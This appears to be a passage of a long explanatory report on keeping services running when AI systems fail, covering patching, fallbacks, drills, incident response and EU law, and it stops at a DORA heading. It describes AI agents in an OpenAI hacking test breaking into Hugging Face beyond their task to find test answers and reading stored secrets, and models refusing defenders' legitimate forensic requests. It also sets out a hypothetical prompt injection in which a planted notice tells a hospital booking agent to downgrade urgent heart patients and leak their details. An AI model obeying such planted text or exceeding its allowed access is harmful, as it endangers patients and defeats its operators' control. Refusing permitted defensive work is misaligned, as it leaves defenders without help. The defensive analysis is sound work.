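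To reverse a change quickly, an operator has to know which change did the harm. The FAA's network recovered after L3Harris blocked the Arkansas site and a second one in Texas, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Duffy complained that the company took too long to find the sites. Some harm also remains after the reversal. If a program has written wrong entries into a payroll database, restoring the old program doesn't correct them. And a bank that removes a security patch brings back the original flaw, which the $50,000 figure doesn't account for. The bank would have to disconnect the gateway from the internet, or protect it in some other way, until a better patch arrived.

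### What this means for patching deadlines

In May 2026, six months before the outages, the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to fix technical flaws faster because of AI, while American regulators had set no formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). Pushing for faster fixes is sensible, because in the model, raising the daily chance of intrusion from 0.2% to 1% cuts the best delay by almost nine-tenths.

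A single deadline for all patches would still be a mistake. A one-day limit would raise the bank's expected loss from $227,000 to $343,000 when few attackers are interested in the flaw. A seven-day limit would let the expected loss reach $1.4 million when many are. The deadline should therefore depend on the threat and be shortest for flaws that attackers are already using and can reach from the internet.

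The right deadline also depends on who suffers if the patch fails. The bank's $10 million covers only its own losses, but when air traffic control stops, airlines and passengers bear most of the cost. If a bad patch would cost everyone $50 million, the best delay at the lower intrusion risk rises to 2 × ln(31.25), or about 6.9 days. An intrusion into such a system could also harm outsiders, which is a reason to patch sooner, so a regulator would need to estimate the harm from both a bad patch and an intrusion before setting a deadline.

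A better rule would set one deadline for starting and another for finishing. For example, the operator would have to patch its first machines within a day and the rest within a few days, but could stop if the first ones failed. While it waited for a corrected patch, it would have to block attacks on the flaw by other means. The operator would then have no reason to continue a failing installation just to meet the deadline.

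Regulators should also look at more than speed. If they count only the days until a patch is installed, they will rate firms that skip testing the highest. They could also ask each firm how many patches it has had to reverse and how long each reversal took. A firm that has never reversed a patch, even as an exercise, can't know whether it would take an hour or a day.

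## How can a service keep working when its AI fails?

A service keeps working if it has a fallback that doesn't fail along with its AI system. The fallback might be another company's model, a downloaded model on the operator's own machines, an ordinary program or staff. A backup often shares some part with the system it replaces, and the operator may discover this only when both stop. Staff are the most independent option, but they are slow and may be out of practice if the AI system usually does the work.

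### Keeping the failure small

An operator can cap how many actions an AI system takes per hour, which limits the harm it can do before anyone notices a fault. If an insurer's AI agent can change at most 20 customer records an hour and staff notice a fault after six hours, they have at most 120 records to check. They also need to know which changes the agent made. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other security agencies from seven countries, therefore recommends logging an AI system's actions under its own identity. The cap fails if someone raises it during a busy week and forgets to lower it.

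A power station can also keep its AI system off the network that runs its machines. CISA and its partners recommend that the plant send data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing connection into the plant's network. An intruder who takes over the AI system then can't use it to reach the turbines. The separation breaks down if the plant later buys a device whose built-in AI needs an internet connection. It also doesn't stop an engineer from reading a bad recommendation on one screen and typing it into another.

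### Going back to an earlier version

After a bad update, the quickest fallback is the previous version of the same model. The operator has to keep the instructions, settings and documents that worked with that version, because it may make mistakes when given instructions written for the new one.

An operator that runs its own model can keep old versions indefinitely, but a model provider's customer can use only the versions the provider still offers, and loses them all if the provider goes down. The fault may also lie outside the model, as with the April problem in Claude Code, which affected old and new models alike. Returning to an older model can also bring back old weaknesses, since recent models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025.

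### The arithmetic of a second provider

Suppose each of two model providers is down 0.5% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service that relies on one of them loses its model for about 44 hours a year. If the two fail independently, they are both down for only about 13 minutes:

0.5% × 0.5% × 8,760 hours = 0.22 hours.

Now suppose that one-tenth of each provider's downtime comes from something that stops both, such as a fault in a cloud company they both use. Each provider is then down 0.05% of the time for the shared reason and 0.45% for reasons of its own:

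(0.05% + 0.45% × 0.45%) × 8,760 hours = 4.6 hours.

The shared cause accounts for nearly all of the 4.6 hours and makes the result about 20 times worse. Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor.

| Arrangement | Hours a year without a model |
|---|---|
| One provider | 43.8 |
| Two providers, independent failures | 0.2 |
| Two providers, one-twentieth of downtime shared | 2.4 |
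| Two providers, one-tenth of downtime shared | 4.6 |
| Three providers, one-tenth of downtime shared by all three | 4.4 |
| Two independent providers behind one gateway that is down 0.1% of the time | 9.0 |

Adding a third provider prevents about ten minutes of downtime a year, while halving the downtime that providers share prevents more than two hours. An operator with two providers should therefore look for what they have in common before paying for a third.

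**Shared gateways and clouds.** Many firms reach both providers through one AI gateway, which can switch between them automatically. But if the gateway stops, firms can reach neither provider. In the table, a gateway that is five times as reliable as either provider still causes most of the downtime. The operator needs a second route that bypasses the gateway and has its own keys, stored elsewhere. Two providers may also rent machines from the same cloud company or be subject to the same government's orders.

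**Shared base models.** Two products can run in different data centres and still contain the same model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. If a firm had used Cursor with a Moonshot model as its backup, the two would have been more alike than the firm thought. A single outage would probably not have taken both offline, but they could have made the same mistakes and followed the same planted instructions.

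Models from different companies may also be related through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a huge scale to develop their own models. The agencies were concerned with theft, but if they are right, a Chinese backup for an American model may have inherited some of its errors.

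### Downloadable models as a backup

A downloaded model keeps working when its provider goes down, goes bankrupt or has to withdraw the product, because the operator has a copy of the weights. In June 2026, a firm with a suitable model on its own machines could have kept working without anyone's permission.

The firm would also have needed the machines. Renting them only when trouble starts is cheaper, but many others may want them at the same time, and the cloud company itself may have failed. An operator can save money by sizing the backup for urgent work only. The pharmacy receives 60 prescriptions an hour, of which ten are urgent, so its backup could be a sixth of the size.

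Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and two US House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, object to American companies' growing use of them. In a November 2026 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

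The committees' own evidence supports much of the reply. IANS reports that Airbnb runs adapted Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash told them it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one model inside a larger system would take six months. A company can also keep using a downloaded model if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), a Chinese state media article from earlier in the investigation, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry political and say it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

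The chairs' worry about dependence applies less to a backup than to a model in daily use, because a clinic that runs a Chinese model for a few hours a year has time to replace it. Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern, since a buyer who tests only a model's abilities won't notice a backdoor. Cutting the model off from the internet stops it from sending data out, but not from giving a wrong answer when its input contains the backdoor's trigger. A model from any country could have a backdoor, though the chairs have particular reason to worry about developers under Beijing's authority.

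A hospital or utility should therefore use a downloadable model from a developer it trusts more, if one is good enough for the urgent work. The chairs say no American model matches Chinese models on all three of price, performance and flexibility. A backup doesn't have to match them, because it does less work and runs less often. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights to encourage American alternatives. These would also give operators more backups to choose from.

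### Simpler systems and industrial control

Sometimes the best backup contains no AI. The pharmacy could keep an ordinary program that looks up each pair of drugs in a fixed table. It can't interpret a doctor's note, so it passes anything unusual to the pharmacists. Suppose it clears 70% of prescriptions by itself. Of the 60 that arrive each hour, 18 go to the pharmacists, who can check 20 by hand:

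60 × 30% = 18 an hour, which is less than 20.

The queue stops growing, and the pharmacy can carry on for as long as its staff keep up that pace. Without the program, the queue reached its limit in five hours. In the flu outbreak, 80 prescriptions arrive an hour and 24 of them go to the pharmacists. The queue then grows by four an hour and reaches 200 after 50 hours.

The program fails if nobody keeps its data up to date, or if it reads the same drug list as the AI checker and somebody has tampered with that list. The table shows which faults each of the pharmacy's possible fallbacks would survive.

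| Fallback | Faulty new model | Provider outage | Gateway failure | Corrupted drug list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version from the same provider | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Second provider through the same gateway | Usually works | Usually works | Fails | Fails |
| Downloaded model on the pharmacy's own machine | Usually works | Works | Works if it bypasses the gateway | Fails if it uses the same list |
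| Lookup program | Works | Works | Works | Works only with its own list |
| Pharmacists with a reference book | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Simple backups are especially important in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. CISA and its partners published their guidance on AI in these systems in December 2025. It is voluntary, and asks operators to:

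- list every AI component and everything that relies on it;
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which control returns to a non-AI system;
- provide a way back to ordinary automation or manual control for every process that uses AI;
- keep a record of a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore from a backup;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
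- add steps for bypassing or replacing the AI system to their safety and incident plans.

Engineers might set thresholds that keep a water pump between 40% and 80% of full speed, and let an AI system choose the speed within that range to save electricity. If the AI outputs 95%, an ordinary controller takes over and holds the pump at 60%. The thresholds won't catch a bad choice within the range, such as 75%, so the guidance also recommends checking AI output against other sensors. Thresholds that are too strict cause repeated false alarms, which wear operators out and may stop the plant unnecessarily.

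The agencies are most cautious about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise operators to ask suppliers for the ability to turn off AI features, and to check whether a product can run without continuous internet access.

Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes early deployments of AI directly in infrastructure operations, and serious discussion of letting agents make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms. Robert Lee, Dragos' chief executive, expects some AI suppliers to disappear when the market shrinks. He advises operators to ask what their contracts guarantee if a supplier goes bankrupt, and whether they could run the plant by hand or on older equipment. Dragos sells monitoring for such plants, but both questions are sensible regardless.

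Before installing an AI system, an operator should ask how the service would keep working if the AI failed. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) recommends deciding which consequences would be unacceptable before choosing whether to use AI for a function. If losing control of a valve for ten minutes could kill someone, and no person or simple controller could take over in that time, the operator shouldn't let an AI system control that valve.

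### Can people still do the work?

Manual operation requires enough staff who know how to do the job. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they would need in an outage. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, in which Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at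 least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6 percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

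Women also made up 62% of the first group but 55% of the second. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference should have raised the second group's detection rate and can't explain the fall. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, but these were too rare for the study to show a small difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found that only the Polish study gave direct evidence of skill loss after the use of medical AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial in Norway, found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2%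 after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

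The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. An outage is more like the Polish case, because staff who used AI yesterday must work without it today. If both results are right, the first days of an outage are the most dangerous, and performance recovers as staff get back into practice.

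The clinics still have good reason to use AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A clinic that gains eight percentage points on nearly every working day can accept a loss of six during a rare outage. It can also postpone routine examinations until the AI system returns. An ambulance dispatcher can't postpone calls, so a similar loss of skill would be much more serious in that job.

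Aviation offers a clue about which skills fade. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a pharmacist might still look up a pair of drugs quickly but forget to ask about a third drug that isn't on the prescription.

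A manual fallback can run short of supplies as well as staff. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that does blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals couldn't match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which most patients can receive. England's blood service then had to appeal for type O donors. The computers weren't AI systems, but a hospital that loses an AI system could face the same problem if its fallback uses more of a scarce supply.

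Small operators may not have enough staff to do the work manually. Participants in CSET's workshop suggested that infrastructure operators share staff in emergencies. Sharing staff works when one clinic loses its AI system, but not when a provider's failure leaves every clinic in the region needing the same people.

### Drills that would reveal a bad fallback

A written plan doesn't show that the fallback works. An organisation can test it by switching the AI system off, but an easy drill may miss the fallback's weakest parts.

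| What the organisation does | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Blocks the gateway as well as the main model | Whether the second provider has a separate route |
| Starts the drill at the busiest hour, without warning the shift | How long staff take to notice and whether they can cope with peak demand |
| Has a second person check a sample of the manual decisions | Whether staff are working fast by making more mistakes |
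| Continues until the backlog is gone | How long customers really wait |
| Switches back to the AI system | Whether the records made by hand enter it correctly |

The backlog can outlast the outage by hours. If the pharmacy's AI system can check 100 prescriptions an hour when it returns and 60 new ones arrive each hour, it reduces the backlog by only 40 an hour. A backlog of 200 therefore takes five hours to clear.

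A drill can cause harm, as Workday's recovery-site error in November showed. The pharmacy can reduce the risk by keeping its AI checker running but hiding its answers from the pharmacists, while a supervisor compares the two sets of answers. This protects patients and measures the pharmacists' accuracy. It doesn't show whether another part of the service depends on the checker without staff knowing, so the pharmacy should also turn the checker off completely at a quiet time.

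One successful drill proves little. If the switch to a second provider works only three times in four, it has about a 3% chance of working twelve times in a row:

0.75¹² ≈ 3%, but 0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

A year of successful monthly drills is therefore good evidence that the switch fails less than a quarter of the time, but not that it fails less than a tenth of the time. If it fails in one outage out of ten and nobody can repair it before the main provider returns, a service with two otherwise independent providers will have no working model for about 4.6 hours a year, the same as when the providers share a tenth of their downtime. Software can test an automatic switch every night at little cost, and nightly tests would reveal such a weakness within weeks.

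Staff can practise by working without AI for a few hours every month, which keeps them familiar with the job and gives managers a record of their speed and accuracy. The colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice is enough. If the pharmacists' manual rate drops from 20 prescriptions an hour to 15, the pharmacy reaches its backlog limit in under four and a half hours instead of five. Its managers should then either schedule more practice or plan for the shorter time.

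## What should an operator do once an AI system has been attacked?

The operator should first stop the AI system from taking actions, then copy its records, and only then start cleaning up. These steps are part of incident response, the work of detecting, containing, repairing and learning from an attack. Much of it resembles the response to any computer break-in. But a model may follow a planted instruction once and not follow it the next time, so investigators often can't reproduce what happened and have to rely on records made at the time.

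Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that makes 400 outpatient bookings a day. It reads referral letters, consults a folder of notices from the clinics, changes the calendar and sends messages to patients. Attachments sent to a shared mailbox go into the folder automatically. On Monday morning, an attacker emails the mailbox a fake heart clinic notice. The notice contains a hidden instruction to give urgent heart patients routine appointments and send their details to an outside web address.

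### Noticing the attack

On Thursday morning, a nurse notices that the clinic's urgent slots are nearly empty. The virus scanner has found nothing, because the notice contains only text. An engineer reruns one of the requests that the agent had booked wrongly, and this time the agent books it correctly.

Microsoft explains why this is confusing for people trained on ordinary incidents. They are used to replaying an attack, finding the defect and proving that a fix works, because the same input always produces the same bad output. A model may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow. If the agent obeys the hidden line in 20% of the bookings for which it reads the notice, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The engineer needs 14 tests to cut that chance below 5%:

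0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4%.

The hospital could have noticed the attack sooner by monitoring the agent's actions. The web address was new to the agent, so an alert for new addresses would have gone off on Monday. The altered bookings were harder to spot because changing appointments is the agent's job, and each change looks normal by itself. A daily count of urgent patients in routine slots would have revealed them. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had started judging an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as each step. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks this should be standard.

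### Stopping the harm

The nurse calls the duty manager, who cuts the agent off from the calendar, the messaging system and the web. Clerks start booking by hand. The manager needs authority to disconnect the agent without asking anyone. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives a sample division of duties in which an engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team is consulted. A hospital's night shift shouldn't have to wait for that consultation before disconnecting the agent.

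The coalition, an industry group, also recommends making forensic copies before containing the attack. Following this literally would let the agent keep misbooking patients while engineers copy files. The hospital can safely cut off the agent's tools first, since this takes seconds and erases nothing. It should finish copying before it restarts the agent, clears its memory or deletes the notice, because each of these would destroy evidence.

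Meanwhile, engineers can block the outside address, replace the agent's keys and stop anyone from editing the folder. They should also check whether other AI systems read the same folder, since those systems may be following the same instruction.

### Preserving the evidence

After an attack on an AI system, investigators need the exact text that the model read and wrote, as well as the copies of disks and network logs they would take after an ordinary break-in. They will have that text only if the hospital was already recording it. The table is based on the coalition's list of what to log.

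| What to record for each booking | What it tells the hospital |
|---|---|
| Time, session number and the user or agent responsible | Which actions belong together |
| The full prompt, including the hospital's standing instructions | What the model was told to do |
| The documents the agent retrieved, in the version it read | Which bookings involved the fake notice |
| The model's raw answer | What it decided, since a rerun may give another answer |
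| Every use of a tool, with the data sent and received | Which appointments changed and whose details leaked |
| The model's name, version and settings | Whether an update could be the cause instead |
| Changes to the agent's memory | Whether the instruction could survive a restart |

The record of retrieved documents saves the most work. By Thursday morning the agent has made 1,200 bookings since the notice arrived. At five minutes each, a clerk would need 100 hours to check them all. If the clerk can see from the record that the agent read the notice for only 90 of them, checking takes seven and a half hours. If the attack succeeds 20% of the time, about 18 of those 90 bookings should be wrong.

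Storing the log costs little, since it grows by only about 15 gigabytes a year if each booking produces 100 kilobytes of text. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log contains patients' details and will attract the kind of thief who steals prompts from model providers. The hospital should limit who can read the log and delete entries after a set period. That period shouldn't be very short, because a planted document can sit unread for months. If the hospital has asked its model provider not to store prompts, its own log may be the only record of them.

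If investigators ask another model to summarise the logs, the planted instruction in them could manipulate that model too. The coalition warns that AI tools used in an investigation can become targets, and suggests running them in an isolated environment. The hospital should also prevent these tools from sending messages or changing records.

### Removing the cause

Engineers delete the notice and then look for copies. Many agents search an index built from their documents instead of the documents themselves, so the hospital has to rebuild the index too. The hospital should also delete any entries in the agent's memory that came from the notice.

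The attacker can send another notice tomorrow with different wording, and no patch will make the model immune. The hospital therefore has to change the system around the model. A person should approve new documents before they enter the folder, and the agent should be able to reach only a short list of web addresses.

Some attacks are harder to undo:

- **A poisoned model.** Suppose the hospital retrains its agent every night on the previous day's bookings. The wrong bookings have then become training examples, and deleting the notice doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The hospital has to return to Sunday's version or retrain on corrected records. This is possible only if it kept the old version and knows which records went into each round of training.
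- **A backdoor in the provider's model.** The hospital can't retrain a model it doesn't control. It can switch to another one and report what it found.
- **Stolen weights.** A hospital can cancel a stolen password, but it can't recall a stolen model. Replacing the model in daily use makes the copy less useful for practising attacks. If the hospital trained the model on patient records, it should also assume that the thief may be able to extract some of them.

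### Returning to service

The patients come first. A doctor reviews the 18 wrong bookings and gives an earlier appointment to anyone who can't wait. The hospital tells the patients whose details leaked, and may have to notify regulators by a legal deadline.

Engineers then put the saved notice into a test copy of the agent and run it repeatedly. If it never obeys in 149 runs, they can be about 95% confident that it obeys less than 2% of the time, because a model that obeyed 2% of the time would probably have slipped at least once:

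0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 5%.

This result covers only one wording of the attack, so the operator should also test others. The block on outside addresses is easier to test because ordinary software enforces it and should give the same result every time, however the attack changes the model's output.

The operator can return the agent to service in stages, monitoring it more closely throughout. At first the agent proposes bookings and clerks approve them. It then handles routine appointments alone, and finally urgent ones.

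The coalition recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of the incident's end, and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. Thapa and colleagues propose the time between detecting and containing an attack as one measure of whether an AI system is fit for critical infrastructure. The hospital would score very well on this measure if the manager acted within ten minutes of the nurse's call. But the agent had already been misbooking patients for three days, so the review should also measure the time from the first harmful action to containment.

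The operator should also settle who will do what in the next attack. Thapa and colleagues expect unclear responsibility between vendor and operator to delay the response. The coalition would make providers responsible for the model and the machines it runs on, and customers responsible for managing prompts, filtering, and detecting incidents. The hospital's contract should therefore say how quickly the provider must hand over its logs, and include a telephone number that someone answers at night.

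### Which guide to follow

Four guides cover parts of this work. The US government published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, and NIST revised its general guide to incident response that April. OWASP, a software security non-profit, released its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* in July, and the coalition's framework appeared in the autumn.

| Guide | Intended reader | What the hospital would use it for | Main gap |
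|---|---|---|---|
| Government playbook | AI companies, operators and agencies | Deciding what to tell the government and what help to expect | Little on repairing the system |
| NIST's general guide | Any organisation | Setting up roles, plans and reviews | Not specific to AI |
| OWASP | Security staff without deep knowledge of AI | Working out which layer of an AI system has failed | Aimed at generative AI, so less use for older predictive systems |
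| Coalition for Secure AI | Engineers, responders and managers | Deciding what to log and how to contain each type of system | Assumes specialists that a small hospital may not have |

The guides fit together fairly well. The coalition built its framework around NIST's stages, and a small hospital could start with the coalition's list of logs and OWASP's help with diagnosis. However, the guides don't share a settled definition of an AI incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes OWASP's statement that no widely accepted one exists. *Expect the unexpected*, by Kumakaw at Google, separates cybersecurity incidents, which affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. The fake notice caused both. If a hospital has a different team for each, it should decide in advance which one takes the first call.

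Little of this advice has been tested realistically. CISA and its partners prepared for the government playbook with a four-hour exercise in which agencies and companies talked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. Such an exercise can show whether people know whom to call, but not whether their logs contain what they need. In four of the coalition's five case studies, researchers demonstrated the attack. The fifth, the Capital One data breach, was a real intrusion but not an attack on an AI system. The coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with hands-on drills and simulated attacks. The hospital could plant a harmless false notice in a test folder and measure how long its staff take to trace it.

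### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented recent response to an attack was at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke in to look for the answers to the test. This was a break-in at an AI company rather than an attempt to mislead a model, so it tests only part of the advice above.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset, which made the company's servers run the intruder's code. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines. The company discovered the break-in when its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected several weak signals. It closed the entry point, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines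 and reported the attack to the police. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the team also recovered some of the intruder's logs from an outside machine that the intruder had used as a base. In the same timeline, the company reported that the intruder had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test. On 16 July Hugging Face had said only that it was still checking whether customer data was affected, so it had nothing to retract.

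One of the security chiefs who wrote a post-mortem describes another difficulty in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. The intruder left pieces of test code that investigators couldn't tell from rootkits, which are programs that hide an attacker's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which the writer thinks is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from misleading evidence. The article also recommends scattering fake passwords and systems around a network, because an AI agent can't easily tell them from real ones and any use of them is a clear warning.

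The damage could have been much worse. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The response has therefore not been tested against an intruder that tries to destroy things.

### What slow attribution cost

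Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. The table follows OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the attacker still unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
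| 19 | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network; at 17:37 it starts stopping the tests |
| 20 | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

The link was stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI found them among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

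The companies had been in touch three days earlier, on 17 July. If they had compared server names and stolen credentials then, they might have made the connection, although OpenAI doesn't say how much Hugging Face had found by that point. A victim should share such details privately with the companies that contact it, even if they present themselves as worried customers.

The clearest harm was to OpenAI. The tests kept running after the alert, and on 19 July, before the order to stop, agents broke further into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI would probably have avoided this if it had stopped the tests on 17 July.

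The costs to Hugging Face are harder to separate from those of the attack, because the company would have had to replace credentials and rebuild machines in any case. Had it known that the intruder was taking a hacking test, it might have understood the strange code sooner and rebuilt less. Owners of other accounts the agents had used also had to wait for a warning. Nobody has published an estimate of these costs in money or working hours.

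OpenAI had an even earlier chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to a test of the same kind, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It plans to define which behaviour staff must report upwards and who may pause or shut down a test, the same authority the hospital's duty manager needed.

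Misidentifying the attacker could have done more harm than taking longer to identify it. Schneier argues that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the intrusion would have been an international crisis. He also asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion.

### Did defenders have the models they needed?

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked many of these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

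In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting security. The agents ran with many of their usual safeguards reduced or switched off, while the people trying to stop them were not allowed the same help. OpenAI's statement on the incident (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, as wanting "broad access to AI for every defender".

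The case has limits. Hugging Face did have a capable model and finished the analysis in hours, and nobody has said how much time the refusals wasted. The company has engineers and machines that most victims lack. If providers simply removed the safeguards, criminals would get the same help. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

A better solution is for providers to verify defenders' identities and give them fuller access. OpenAI has a programme for this, but admitted Hugging Face only after the intrusion. A hospital should apply in advance, because it won't have time to prove its identity during an attack. Even approved access can fail if the provider is down or its safeguards still refuse, so the SANS article argues that the fallback should be a tested model, not an exception process.

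Many operators would have to download the model they test. If Congress barred Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure, as two House committee chairs want, some American operators could lose the option that Hugging Face used. A small hospital may not be able to afford the machines to run any large model, but several hospitals could share a security team that has them. The team could test its model on practice-attack logs that contain real attack commands, and check whether it finds the planted steps and explains them without refusing.

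## What do European and British laws already require?

A large hospital in the EU must already plan for cyberattacks and warn the authorities of a serious one within 24 hours. These duties include attacks on AI systems because the law covers computer systems in general. The EU's security rules specifically for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027. Britain's main new law on the subject is still a bill, due back in the House of Lords on 7 December 2026.

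### NIS2: hospitals, utilities and other essential services

The broadest of these laws is NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity in 18 sectors, including health, energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure. It generally covers organisations with at least 50 staff, plus some smaller ones. Each EU country had to write the directive into its own law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 countries that hadn't finished.

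Article 21 requires organisations to prepare for attacks by assessing their risks, controlling who can use their systems, checking the security of their direct suppliers, and planning for backups, recovery and crisis management. Senior managers must approve these measures, and authorities can hold them liable for failures. The directive doesn't limit how long a service may be down or require anyone to practise working without an AI system.

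An incident under NIS2 is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. This includes attacks, such as a planted instruction, and accidents, such as a faulty update. An organisation must report any incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. The Commission has set exact thresholds for cloud companies, such as a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, but each country decides how to apply the general test to hospitals.

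The organisation must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within a month of that notification. Reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, is voluntary.

NIS2 divides organisations into "essential" and "important" ones, mostly by size and sector. Countries must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential organisations, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. Authorities can inspect an essential organisation at any time, but they normally need evidence of a problem before they inspect an important one.

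NIS2 has no category for companies that provide AI models. A company that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider, depending on how it runs the service and how national authorities interpret the definition.

### DORA: banks, insurers and their suppliers

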